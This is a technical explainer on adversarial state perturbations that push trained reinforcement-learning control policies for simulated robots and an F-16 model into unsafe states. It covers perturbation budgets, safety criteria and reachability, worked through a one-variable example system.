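# Adversarial state perturbations that drive trained control policies into unsafe states

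## What is a control policy, and how can a small change in its state matter?

A control policy is a function that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for that system. A walking robot's policy takes in joint angles and velocities and outputs motor commands. An autopilot's policy takes in speed, altitude and attitude and outputs settings for the engine and control surfaces. Engineers can derive such functions by hand from the equations of motion, but many newer ones are neural networks trained over millions of simulated steps. An adversarial state perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the variables that describe the system, or to the policy's reading of them. It can cause a policy that was working well to bring the system into a state its designers ruled out, such as a robot falling over or a jet exceeding its flight limits.

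Policy and system form a feedback loop. At time step t the system has a state s(t), the list of variables that describe it at that moment. The policy π computes an action a(t) = π(s(t)). The physics, or the simulator that stands in for it, then combines the two into the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

and the loop starts again from there. If neither f nor π contains any randomness, the starting state settles everything that follows. The sequence of states from s(0) to s(T) is a rollout, and T, the number of steps, is the horizon. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company's introduction to the field, notes that people also say "trajectory" or "episode" for a rollout. Horizons in experiments run to hundreds or thousands of steps. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, ran simulated walking robots for 1,000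 steps and a model of the F-16 fighter for 2,000.

Strictly, the policy's input is an observation, which need not equal the state. It may leave out some state variables and include quantities that sensors compute from the state, such as whether a foot touches the ground. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, the F-16 model has 16 state variables and its policy receives 8 numbers, while a one-legged hopping robot has 12 state variables and its policy receives 15. Papers often blur the difference. OpenAI warns that the usual notation puts the symbol for the state where the symbol for the observation belongs. The names of attacks are now ambiguous in the same way, so a "state perturbation" in one paper moves the robot and in another only falsifies its sensor readings.

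Most policies in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program runs the policy, scores each step with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The attack happens after training, when the parameters are fixed.

### A system with one number

A system with a single state variable is enough to show how the loop can magnify a small change. Its state is a number x, its action a number u, and

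x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

When u is zero, x moves a fifth further from zero at each step, much as an upright pole falls faster the further it has tipped. The actuator allows any u between −0.1 and 0.1. The policy observes x exactly and applies u = −x, capped at 0.08 in size, so it never uses the last fifth of the actuator's strength.

Start at x = 0.38. The first step gives 1.2 × 0.38 = 0.456, less 0.08, which is 0.376. The rollout continues like this:

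| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.380 | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.365 | 0.350 | 0.276 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

x falls slowly at first, then faster. Once x is below 0.08, the cap no longer limits u, so u cancels x in full and each further step reduces x to a fifth of its previous value.

The slow start has a simple cause. While the policy pushes at its cap, subtracting 0.4 from both sides of the equation gives

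x(t+1) − 0.4 = 1.2 (x(t) − 0.4)

so the distance between x and 0.4 grows by 20% at every step, on whichever side x happens to lie. From 0.38 the distance is 0.02, on the lower side, and its growth is what carries x down to zero. From any point above 0.4 the same growth carries x upward, and the policy cannot turn it round, because it is already pushing as hard as its cap permits. Exactly at 0.4 the push and the growth balance and x stands still.

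A start at 0.38 therefore looks safe but is only 0.02 below the point where the outcome reverses. The dynamics and the policy are the same on both sides of 0.4, so the reversal doesn't require a fault in either. The early steps give little warning because the state hardly moves near 0.4, and a short rollout could end before the two outcomes look different. Whether the upward drift counts as a failure depends on which states the designer has declared unsafe. Simple algebra gives the tipping point in this example, but no such formula is available for a neural network that steers a robot with dozens of state variables, so the boundary has to be found by search.

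### The perturbation budget

An attacker who can change the state without limit can defeat any policy, for instance by putting the robot on its back. Xiong and colleagues point out that unconstrained perturbations may be unrealistic, or impossible for any defence to undo. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and allow the attacker only changes of size at most ε.

When a state has several coordinates, the size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. Suppose a perturbation changes three coordinates by 0.03, −0.05 and 0.01. The L-infinity norm is the largest change regardless of sign, here 0.05. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.09. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, about 0.059. An L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker may move all of them by up to ε at once, and the permitted states fill a box around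 the original. An L1 budget suits an attacker who concentrates the whole perturbation on a few coordinates and leaves the rest alone. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes L-infinity as the typical choice. With one coordinate, as in the example system, the three norms agree, and ε is the furthest that x may move.

Using one ε for all coordinates is convenient, but it makes the attacker's strength in each coordinate depend on the choice of units, which usually differ between coordinates. Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, the documentation of a widely used simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, gives the cart's position in metres and the pole's angle in radians. The episode ends once the pole leans more than 0.2 radians. An ε of 0.05 therefore permits a shift of 5 centimetres in the cart's position and a tilt of 0.05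 radians (about 2.9 degrees) in the pole, a quarter of the way from upright to failure. If the position were given in centimetres, the same ε would permit a shift of only half a millimetre, a hundred times less, even though the physics and the permitted tilt would be unchanged.

The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by some typical size before applying the norm. A related task, described in Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, ends when the cart passes 2.4 units of length from the centre or the pole passes 0.2095 radians. If each coordinate is divided by its limit, an ε of 0.05 means 5% of that limit, or 0.12 units for the cart and about 0.01 radians for the pole. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) apply the norm to normalised states in their robot experiments. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement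 Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) also uses normalised observations, so that differences of unit do not affect its comparison of how vulnerable a policy is in each dimension.

The mismatch in scale is large in the F-16 model, where the starting airspeed varies over a range of 54 feet per second and the starting angle of attack over 0.00037 radians. The ratio is roughly 146,000 to 1, so no single unscaled ε could suit both. For this model, Xiong and colleagues avoided the problem by basing the attack range on the variation that the benchmark allows in the initial state.

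Scaling also makes budgets hard to compare between papers. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.075 for a simulated hopping robot, and Xiong and colleagues set it to 0.001 for a hopping robot in another simulator. The first value is in normalised units and limits the change to the observation, while the second limits the change to the state, so the first attacker was not necessarily 75 times stronger.

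### From misread images to failed control

The idea of a tiny, worst-case change came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify pictures by adding patterns too faint for people to notice. They called the results adversarial examples. They found the patterns by optimisation, and chance would rarely have produced them. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. When random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added instead, the network still classified about half the digits correctly, though people found them hard to read. Testing a policy with random changes to its state may therefore miss much smaller changes that would make it fail.

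*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of how small input changes can have a large effect. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by εmn. The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows with n. The paper also ties the choice of ε to the precision of the sensor. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes.

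*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to trained policies. It tested policies for four Atari video games, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, by perturbing the screen images before they reached the network. The attack computes the small pixel change that most reduces the network's preference for its top-ranked action. In many cases, changes within an L-infinity limit of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. That limit is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so converting the perturbed image back to 8 bits would erase the change. This attack therefore requires access to the numbers inside the computer and could not work by altering the scene in front of a camera. Under an L1 limit, the attack made a few large changes. In Pong, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one,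 and the policy missed the real ball.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) mapped which action a game-playing policy chose for images close to a given image, and found that small perturbations can drastically change the policy's preferred action.

The explanation from image recognition, that small changes add up across many inputs, applies far less to controllers with few inputs. The input to the Atari policies consists of four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and with an average weight of 0.1 an ε of 0.001 would shift a weighted sum by about 2.8. For the hopping robot's 15 numbers, the same calculation gives 0.0015. But the effects of a perturbation can also build up over time, because a policy has to continue from wherever its last action led, while a classifier starts afresh on each picture. The example system has only one input, and a displacement still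 grows by 20% per step while the policy pushes at its cap.

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first state perturbation attack and describe the attacker's goal as minimizing total reward. That goal is natural in a video game, where reward is the score, but in physical control total reward can be a poor measure of safety. The inverted pendulum task gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, over a default episode of 1,000 steps, so a policy that lets the pole fall at step 950 still earns about 95% of the maximum. Conversely, a walking robot that slows to a shuffle loses much of its reward without endangering anyone.

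Xiong and colleagues instead count an attack as successful only if the rollout after the perturbation enters a state that the designer has declared unsafe, regardless of the reward. They also consider perturbations that are more physical than altered pixels, such as a bump in the ground that shifts a robot slightly or mild turbulence that moves a jet. Reward has remained a common measure, and in the same year Zhang and colleagues scored their attacks by how much reward the policy lost.

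## How is the state space divided into safe and unsafe regions?

An attacker can make a policy perform badly using only its reward, but causing an accident also requires a rule for which states count as one, because reward can rise while safety falls. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked policies for a simulated car that earns reward for running fast and incurs a safety cost when it crosses the edge of its track or exceeds a speed limit. Without an attack, the car averaged a reward of 561 and a safety cost of 0.16 per episode. When they slightly altered its observations to maximize its reward, the averages rose to 625 and 184.

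An older attack, which searches for the observation that most changes the policy's action, reduced reward effectively in the same experiments but failed to raise the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing its task badly may stay away from the risky states.

Even when the reward includes a penalty for accidents, a high total reward does not show that a policy avoided unsafe states. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) uses a simulated motorway in which a car receives 0.5 for high speed and −1 for reaching an unsafe state, so two rewards for speed cancel one violation.

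Xiong and colleagues start instead from a partition. The designer assigns every possible state to the safe set or the unsafe set, and a rollout is safe if none of its states lies in the unsafe set. Their appendix gives the rules for each system:

| System | A state is safe if |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | height is above 0.8 and pitch is below 1 |
| Humanoid | height is above 0.78 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | height is above 0.26 |
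| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | four named joints are off the ground and pitch is below 1 |
| Pendulum | both state variables lie between −0.5 and 0.5 |
| F-16 | airspeed is 300 to 2,500 ft/s, angle of attack −0.17 to 0.79 radians, sideslip within ±0.52 radians, altitude 0 to 45,000 ft, and two accumulated control errors are within limits |

The rules for the walking robots come from the simulator's code, which ends an episode when a robot fails. The F-16 rules come from the aircraft's flight limits and the boundaries of the model, so some may mark where the simulation stops being valid rather than where a jet is in danger.

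A partition can also count dangerous states as safe if its inequalities leave out a limit. As printed, the Hopper rule has no lower limit on pitch, so a robot leaning backward at any angle satisfies it as long as its height stays above 0.8. The F-16 rule has no limit on roll, so a jet flying upside down counts as safe if it stays within the other limits.

### From a rule to a score

A yes-or-no label treats a robot standing upright and a robot about to fall as equally safe. Xiong and colleagues convert the safety rule into a score that is positive when the rule holds and decreases as the robot gets closer to violating it. A search can then rank safe rollouts by how close they came to failure.

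Each inequality in the safety rule is scored as the difference between its two sides, so "height above 0.8" becomes height − 0.8 and "pitch below 1" becomes 1 − pitch. When "and" joins conditions, their combined score is the minimum of their scores, because one broken condition breaks the rule. When "or" joins them, it is the maximum, because one satisfied condition is enough. A Hopper at height 0.85 and pitch 0.7 scores 0.05 on height and 0.3 on pitch, so if the rule requires both conditions, the state scores 0.05.

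A rollout gets the score of its worst state, even if later states score higher. If a Hopper passes through states that score 0.15, 0.05 and −0.01, the rollout scores −0.01 and is unsafe.

Some conditions have no distance to measure, such as whether a joint of the HalfCheetah touches the ground. The definition assigns an equality a fixed positive number when it holds and zero when it fails, so a contact rule coded as an equality drops straight to zero with no values in between.

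The variables' different units cause a problem here, as they did for the perturbation budget. At the start of an F-16 run, the angle of attack is about 0.0035 radians, which is 0.178 above its lower limit. The airspeed is about 200 ft/s above its lower limit, and the altitude is more than 3,000 feet. The score is the smallest of these margins, 0.178. If the angle stayed constant, altitude would not affect the score until the jet was 0.178 feet, or about two inches, above the ground. The score still separates safe states from unsafe ones correctly, but it is nearly useless as a measure of how close the jet is to a crash. Rescaling again fixes the problem, this time by dividing each margin by the width of that variable's permitted range.

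In the example system, x is unsafe when |x| exceeds 1. The safe rule is "x above −1 and x below 1", and its score is min(x + 1, 1 − x), which equals 1 − |x|. A rollout's score is that of its worst state. The rollout from 0.38 has its worst state at the start and scores 0.62. From 0.42, x reaches 0.93 at step 18 and 1.04 at step 19, so a rollout of 18 steps scores 0.07 and is safe, but one more step lowers the score to −0.04 and makes the rollout unsafe. Whether a policy failed therefore depends on the horizon, which must be reported with the result.

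### Set, cost and formula

Entry into a forbidden set is the simplest criterion of failure, and a single bad step is enough to meet it. Researchers who train policies to respect safety limits more often restrict the safety cost. They work with a constrained Markov decision process, a model in which every step yields both a reward r and a cost c, and look for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ κ

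Here E is the average over rollouts, κ (kappa) is the cost threshold, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later steps less weight. This form suits quantities that build up, such as an electric car's energy use, where no single moment of use is a failure. In the example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the car's total energy use before it reaches a charging station must stay below what its battery holds.

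A cost can also represent a forbidden set. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and γ equals 1, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. *FISAR* (2020) describes this conversion for finite horizons. When κ is 0, a policy passes only if it has no chance of entering the unsafe set, but with a larger κ, a policy can pass even if it has some chance of entering it.

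Suppose the example system starts at 0.38 in 99 of 100 runs and at 0.42 in the other, and each run lasts 100 steps. The bad run is unsafe for 82 steps, from step 19 to step 100, so the expected cost per run is 0.82. The policy passes under a threshold of 1, although one run in a hundred leaves the safe set and never returns. Discounting hides the failure further. With γ at 0.9, the bad run's cost falls from 82 to about 1.35 because its violations come late.

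An expected cost of 0.82 could come from 1 run in 100 that spends 82 steps in the unsafe set, or from 82 runs in 100 that each spend one step there. The chance of failure is 1% in the first case and 82% in the second, but the expected cost is the same. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and use the fact that the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected undiscounted cost below 0.01 therefore keeps the failure rate below 1%, but a low failure rate does not imply a low cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a suitable cost limit can imply a limit on the probability of failure without being equivalent to it. They extend a training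 method to use the probability limit directly.

Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the expected cost at all, whether or not the total passes κ. Their theory supports this definition when violating the constraint would earn more reward. A policy with an expected cost below κ could then gain reward by imitating a violating policy in a small share of episodes, so the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ, and any increase violates the constraint. The result applies to averages, not single rollouts, and its proof gives the policy an extra on-off variable for switching between behaviours. The trained policies in their experiments, however, had costs close to zero. One of the weaker attacks raised the car's cost from 0.16 to 3.7, and whether that is a failure or only a deterioration depends on κ.

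The remaining criterion is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, which combines conditions on the state with operators over time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses these formulas to separate what a policy must achieve from what it must avoid. In one of its tasks, a robot must eventually come within a goal's radius and always stay outside the nearest hazard's radius. The scoring resembles that of Xiong and colleagues. "Always" takes the minimum score over the rollout and "eventually" takes the maximum, so the score of "always safe" is the score of the worst state. Formulas can also contain deadlines. For example, "whenever speed exceeds the limit, it drops back within five steps" allows the speed to exceed the limit for three steps, which a forbidden set would count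 as a failure.

Three 20-step rollouts of the example system show how the verdicts differ. The cost limit is five unsafe steps, and the formula requires |x| never to exceed 1 and to fall below 0.1 at least once.

| Start | Forbidden set | Cost limit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | passes | passes, no unsafe steps | passes, x is 0.092 at step 15 |
| 0.40 | passes | passes, no unsafe steps | fails, x stands still at 0.40 |
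| 0.42 | fails at step 19 | passes, two unsafe steps | fails |

The rollout from 0.40 does no harm, but it doesn't complete the task either. If an attacker caused it and the report recorded only that "the specification was violated", a reader could mistake a stalled system for an accident, so it matters which half of the formula failed.

Jiang and colleagues use the same scoring to argue that lowering a policy's reward need not endanger anything, even when the reward includes safety. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a goal of radius 0.3 and 0.4 metres clear of the nearest hazard. The goal condition scores −1.7 and the safety condition scores 0.4. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, −1.7. An attacker who wants to lower that score does so by keeping the robot away from the goal, without needing to push it towards the hazard. This argument holds only until the robot reaches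 the goal. After that, the score for the goal condition (the "eventually" part of the formula) stays positive, and the safety score can become the smaller one.

### True states and camera images

All three criteria apply to states, yet many policies receive images. Wu and colleagues insist that safety has meaning only for the true state, partly because a state consists of a few quantities that people can interpret, such as vehicle positions, so a designer can write a rule for them. In the motorway task, a state is unsafe if the car has collided or is within 1 unit of distance of another vehicle. Nobody can write that rule as inequalities over thousands of pixel values. Their controller therefore uses one network to estimate the other vehicles' positions from the image and another to choose the action from those estimates. But they always check for collisions using the true positions, which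 the simulator supplies.

Another reason to judge safety from the true state is that an attacker who can alter the image can also falsify the result of any safety check based on it, in either direction. Two cars may touch while the image shows a gap, or a false obstacle may register as a collision that never occurred. Jiang and colleagues' formal definition of an effective attack has this weakness as printed, because it scores the sequence of perturbed observations. An attacker could satisfy it by reporting a false distance to a hazard while the robot stayed well clear. Their optimisation problem for the attacker scores the true next state, which is the sensible reading.

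The rule is harder to follow outside a simulator, where no one has direct access to the true state. Wu and colleagues assume that developers of safety-critical systems will log and annotate the true state during training.

### States that no policy can save

The safe label describes only the current state. Every F-16 run in Xiong and colleagues' experiments begins with the nose 65 to 73 degrees below the horizon at about 3,500 feet. If the jet held that course, it would hit the ground in six to eight seconds, but the state satisfies every rule in the table. The policy has time to pull up, but it might not if the jet were a little lower or faster, and the state would still be labeled safe.

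Control theorists study this problem with reachability analysis. They compute the *backward reachable tube* of the unsafe set, which *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines as the set of states from which the system will be in the unsafe set at some point within time T, whatever the controller does. States in the tube that are still labeled safe are unrecoverable.

The safety score gives a way to compute the tube. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a value function

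V(x) = max over controls of (min over time of the score)

so V(x) is the best worst-state score that any controller can achieve from x. If V(x) is negative, even the best controller ends up breaking the rule.

For the example system the calculation takes one line. The strongest push toward zero is 0.1, and for positive x it gives

x(t+1) − 0.5 = 1.2 (x(t) − 0.5)

This is the equation from the first section with 0.5 in place of 0.4. From any point above 0.5, x rises even when the actuator pushes down at full strength. Over a horizon of T steps, the unrecoverable states are those above 0.5 + 0.5/1.2ᵀ. This boundary is 0.70 for 5 steps, 0.58 for 10 and 0.51 for 20, and it approaches 0.5 as T grows. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) notes that the tube typically stops expanding after some time, and its method relies on that final tube.

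The same analysis works for one fixed policy. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) computes the states from which a system reaches failure when a given controller steers it, and uses them to find that controller's weak points. For the capped policy in the example that boundary is 0.4. By symmetry the same limits hold below zero:

| Size of x | Designer's label | This policy | Best possible policy |
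|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | safe | stays safe | stays safe |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | safe | fails | stays safe |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | safe | fails | fails |
| above 1 | unsafe | already failed | already failed |

Half of the region that the designer calls safe is beyond rescue, and a further tenth is beyond this policy's ability.

Including disturbances in the definition can change which states count as safe. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) counts a state as unsafe if the controller cannot avoid failure from it under the worst disturbance the model allows. In the example, an adverse push of up to 0.02 per step would move the best policy's boundary from 0.5 to 0.4, because the push cancels as much of that policy's strength as the capped policy leaves unused.

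The other is the wording "every control", which some papers replace with "some control". *Reachability as a Unifying Framework for Computing Helicopter Safe Operating Conditions* (2020) uses the same name, backward reachable tube, for the states from which a pilot *can* reach a target. That definition suits a target such as a safe landing. If the target were the unsafe set of the example, the tube would cover the whole number line, because a bad enough controller can drive x past 1 from any start.

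These boundaries affect how far a failure can be attributed to the policy. A perturbation that moves x from 0.38 to 0.42 exposes a fault in the policy, since another policy with the same actuator would have brought x back. A perturbation to 0.52 exposes the limits of the actuator, or a perturbation budget too large to test anything. Xiong and colleagues count both as failures of the policy. They acknowledge that some of the states they found may be unrecoverable by any policy, and describe a robot whose forward momentum makes it fall whatever it does next. The number of failures is therefore an upper limit on how many a better policy could have avoided from the same perturbed states.

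A policy may be partly responsible for a failure from an unrecoverable state, because its earlier actions may have brought the system close to that state. A robot running at full speed near the limit of what it can control has only a small margin, and with a slower gait it might have recovered from the same bump. In the example, the start at 0.38 is given, so the policy did not cause the small margin there.

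One remedy would be to exclude unrecoverable states from the safe set, leaving the largest set within which some controller can keep the system indefinitely. But *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* describes finding this set as computationally demanding in high dimensions, and the humanoid has 47 state variables. Researchers can still show that a particular perturbed state is recoverable by finding a controller that rescues the system from it, as Xiong and colleagues' backup controller did in most of their tests. If every attempt fails, the state may be unrecoverable, or an untried controller might succeed.

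## What exactly counts as an adversarial state attack?

Xiong and colleagues define an adversarial state attack by comparing two runs of the same policy. One starts normally and stays safe. The other starts from a state very close to one that the first run passed through, and it ends up in the unsafe set. An attack has to meet six conditions:

1. The policy π runs from an allowed starting state for T steps, and none of the states s(0), …, s(T) is unsafe.
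2. The attacker may change only certain dimensions of the state, D.
3. The attacker picks any step k from 0 to T.
4. A new state s′ replaces s(k). It differs from s(k) only in D, and by at most ε in any one dimension (the L-infinity norm).
5. The same policy runs on from s′ with no further interference.
6. This second run reaches a state in the unsafe set U.

The paper uses ϕ for the choice of dimensions and φ for the safety rule. These are two forms of the same Greek letter and are easy to confuse, which is why this report uses D.

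The attack set of one safe rollout τ contains every s′ that meets the conditions:

Att(τ) = { s′ : for some k, s′ is within ε of s(k) in the dimensions D, and π run from s′ reaches U }

A policy has many safe rollouts, at least one for each starting state from which it stays safe. The attack set of the policy is the union over all of them:

Adv = ⋃ Att(τ), over all safe rollouts τ

Xiong and colleagues call the search for this whole union intractable in general, so an experiment finds only some of its members.

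### What each condition does

The original rollout has to be safe because otherwise the failure might not be due to the perturbation. This condition also leaves out failures that happen without an attack. If a policy falls over from half of its ordinary starting states, the attacker works only on rollouts from the other half. The number of attacks should therefore be reported with the policy's ordinary failure rate.

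For D, Xiong and colleagues choose dimensions that feed into the policy's input, often spatial ones such as joint positions, angles and velocities. For the humanoid, they keep only the nine features that mattered most in a first round of attacks. Narrowing D can only shrink the attack set, since a larger D permits every change that a smaller one does, but it leaves fewer directions to search.

The free choice of k matters because a system's margin for error changes as it moves. A running robot may recover from a nudge while both feet are near the ground but fall after the same nudge in mid-stride. A test that perturbs only the starting state would miss this.

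Condition 5 has a useful consequence. If the policy's action depends only on the current state, and the physics does not depend on the clock, then continuing from s′ at step k is the same as starting a fresh rollout at s′. Xiong and colleagues test their attacks in exactly this way, by initialising the simulator at the perturbed state. The shortcut would fail for a policy that carries information over from earlier steps, unless the state included that memory. (The F-16 model's state does include three accumulated control errors.)

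The attack set is therefore the overlap between the region from which this policy fails (everything above 0.4 in the example system) and the ε-neighbourhood of the safe rollouts. Retraining the policy can change both regions. Changing ε, D or the allowed starting states changes only the neighbourhood.

### The example with a budget of 0.03

In the earlier safe rollout from 0.38, the only dimension is x, so D is x. The rollout's distance to the boundary at 0.4 is 0.020 at step 0, then 0.024, 0.029 and 0.035. With ε = 0.03, the attacker can cross the boundary only while that distance is below 0.03, at steps 0 to 2.

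| Step of the attack | x after adding 0.03 | Steps until x exceeds 1 | Step on the original clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 26 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 35 | 37 |
| 3 | 0.395 | never | never |

The attack set of this rollout is the interval from just above 0.40 up to 0.41. Steps 1 and 2 add nothing to it because the states available at those steps already lie inside the interval available at step 0. This definition treats an attack as a state and doesn't record when the attacker reached it, so an engineer can't use the size of the attack set to determine how long the system stays exposed.

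A random perturbation of up to 0.03 in either direction crosses the boundary one time in six at step 0, one time in ten at step 1 and one time in fifty at step 2.

The union over rollouts depends on the allowed starting states. If these range from 0 to 0.38, the union is the same interval, because no rollout from a lower start comes closer to 0.4. If they range up to 0.395, the union extends to 0.425.

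All of this assumes one perturbation per rollout. Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to black-box safety validation, notes that a sequence of disturbances is much harder to search for than a single one, but a sequence also gives the attacker more power. In the example, a single push at step 0 has to exceed 0.02. An attacker who can push at every step needs only a little over 0.0033 each time, because each earlier push has grown by the time the next one arrives. So a policy that withstands any one perturbation within ε may still fail under repeated ones, and Xiong and colleagues' definition does not cover that case.

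### Why the perturbation has to be small and natural

Xiong and colleagues want perturbed states to be *natural*, meaning that they come from perturbing only what the physics allows and that the controller can reasonably be expected to respond sensibly in them. An attack on a drone may not create an obstacle, suspend gravity or stop the wind instantly. They also want the policy's inputs to stay close to those it normally receives, since a failure on wholly unfamiliar input would be little evidence of how the policy behaves in ordinary operation.

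Neither requirement appears in the formal conditions, under which s′ need only belong to the state space and lie within ε of a visited state. The bound ε is therefore the only means of enforcing them, but a small distance does not guarantee a possible state. If a hopping robot stands with its foot on the floor and the attacker lowers its body by ε without bending the leg, the foot ends up slightly inside the floor. Conversely, a strong gust is natural but may shift a jet by far more than ε.

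The definition also treats every state within ε as equally natural. Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three goals for an adversary: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two require a model of which disturbances occur and how often. Adversarial state attacks have the first goal, so an attack shows that a failure exists near a safe rollout, but not whether that failure is likely to occur in practice.

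### How the budget was chosen

For the four walking robots, there is no benchmark for how large a disturbance the environment can produce. Xiong and colleagues therefore raised ε until random perturbations could drive every policy into an unsafe state. Starting at 0.001, they ran 1,000 simulations of each available policy with random perturbations to the initial state. If any policy stayed safe in all of its simulations, they added 0.0005 to ε and repeated the test.

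| Robot | Policies | Final ε | Increases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ant | 5 | 0.0075 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 0.02 | 38 |

This procedure stops only when every policy has failed at least once, so every walking robot's policy was bound to fail during the study. The attack's success on all of them is therefore not evidence that they are fragile in any absolute sense. The experiments can still show how much more often a directed search succeeds than a random one at the same ε, and how policies for the same robot compare.

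The shared ε for a group of policies depends on the most robust one. In the example system, starting from 0.38, the procedure stops at ε = 0.0205 for the policy capped at 0.08. This is the first value that reaches past that policy's boundary of 0.4, and it lets an attacker succeed only at step 0. If the group also includes a policy that uses the actuator's full strength of 0.1, and so has a boundary of 0.5, the shared ε has to rise to just over 0.12 before that policy fails too. An attacker can then succeed against the capped policy at steps 0 to 9, even though that policy hasn't changed.

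The Hopper and the humanoid failed at the first value tried, 0.001, so a smaller ε might also have made them fail. The procedure as described has no comparison runs without a perturbation. If a policy occasionally falls over from ordinary starts, some of its failures during this calibration may have had nothing to do with ε.

The final ε also depends on chance. A policy that fails after one random perturbation in 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs. If it fails after one in 10,000, the chance is about 10%. The final ε is therefore roughly where the toughest policy fails once in 1,000 random trials. A different number of trials would have given a different ε, and hence different attack rates.

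The budgets for the remaining systems, including the F-16, come from the benchmarks' own ranges for the initial state. This avoids tuning ε to produce failures, but the ranges differ widely in size relative to the safe limits. The pendulum's variables may start anywhere within ±0.3, and its safe limits are ±0.5. The helicopter's variables start within ±0.0023 at most, and its safe limits are ±8 or wider. Relative to the safe range, the pendulum's budget is about 2,000 times larger than the helicopter's, so a difference in how often the two policies fail would be due more to the budgets than to the policies.

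### What the definition leaves open

Condition 6 requires the second run to reach the unsafe set but sets no time limit, while in practice every simulation ends at some point. Three steps in the example are open to attack, but a 20-step test records no failure because the quickest one takes 23 steps. A 30-step test records the failures from attacks at steps 0 and 1 but misses the one from step 2.

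Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how long the perturbed run lasts. After a perturbation at step k, the run can get a full T steps or only the T − k left in the original rollout. With T = 36, the attack at step 2 needs 35 steps, so it succeeds if the run gets all 36 and fails if it gets only the remaining 34. Xiong and colleagues treat the perturbed state as a new starting state, which implies a full T steps.

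Restarting the clock after a perturbation can make the definition count a failure as an attack even though it would have happened anyway. From 0.41, the unperturbed system is at 0.78 after 20 steps, so a 20-step test labels that rollout safe. If the clock restarts at step 20 after an arbitrarily small perturbation, x passes 1 within a few more steps. One way to detect such cases is to continue the original rollout, unperturbed, for as long as the perturbed one runs.

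An *invariant set* is a region that the system never leaves once inside. If this set lies inside the safe set, a finite run that reaches it shows that the trajectory will stay safe from then on. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses this to extend a finite-time guarantee to all future time. In the example, the states from −0.4 to 0.4 form such a set for the capped policy. The perturbed state 0.395 lies in it, so the entry "never" in the table needs no simulation. For a neural network that controls a walking robot, such a set is usually unknown, so a run that ends without failure doesn't show whether the robot would fail later.

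A perturbed state may also be unsafe before the policy has acted. An attacker who can move the pendulum by 0.3 could shift it from 0.25 to 0.55, outside the limit of 0.5. This would count as a successful attack under the definition, because a rollout's worst state may be its first. The definition of probabilistic safety in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring every starting state to lie in the safe set. Adding the same requirement for s′ would fix the definition of an attack.

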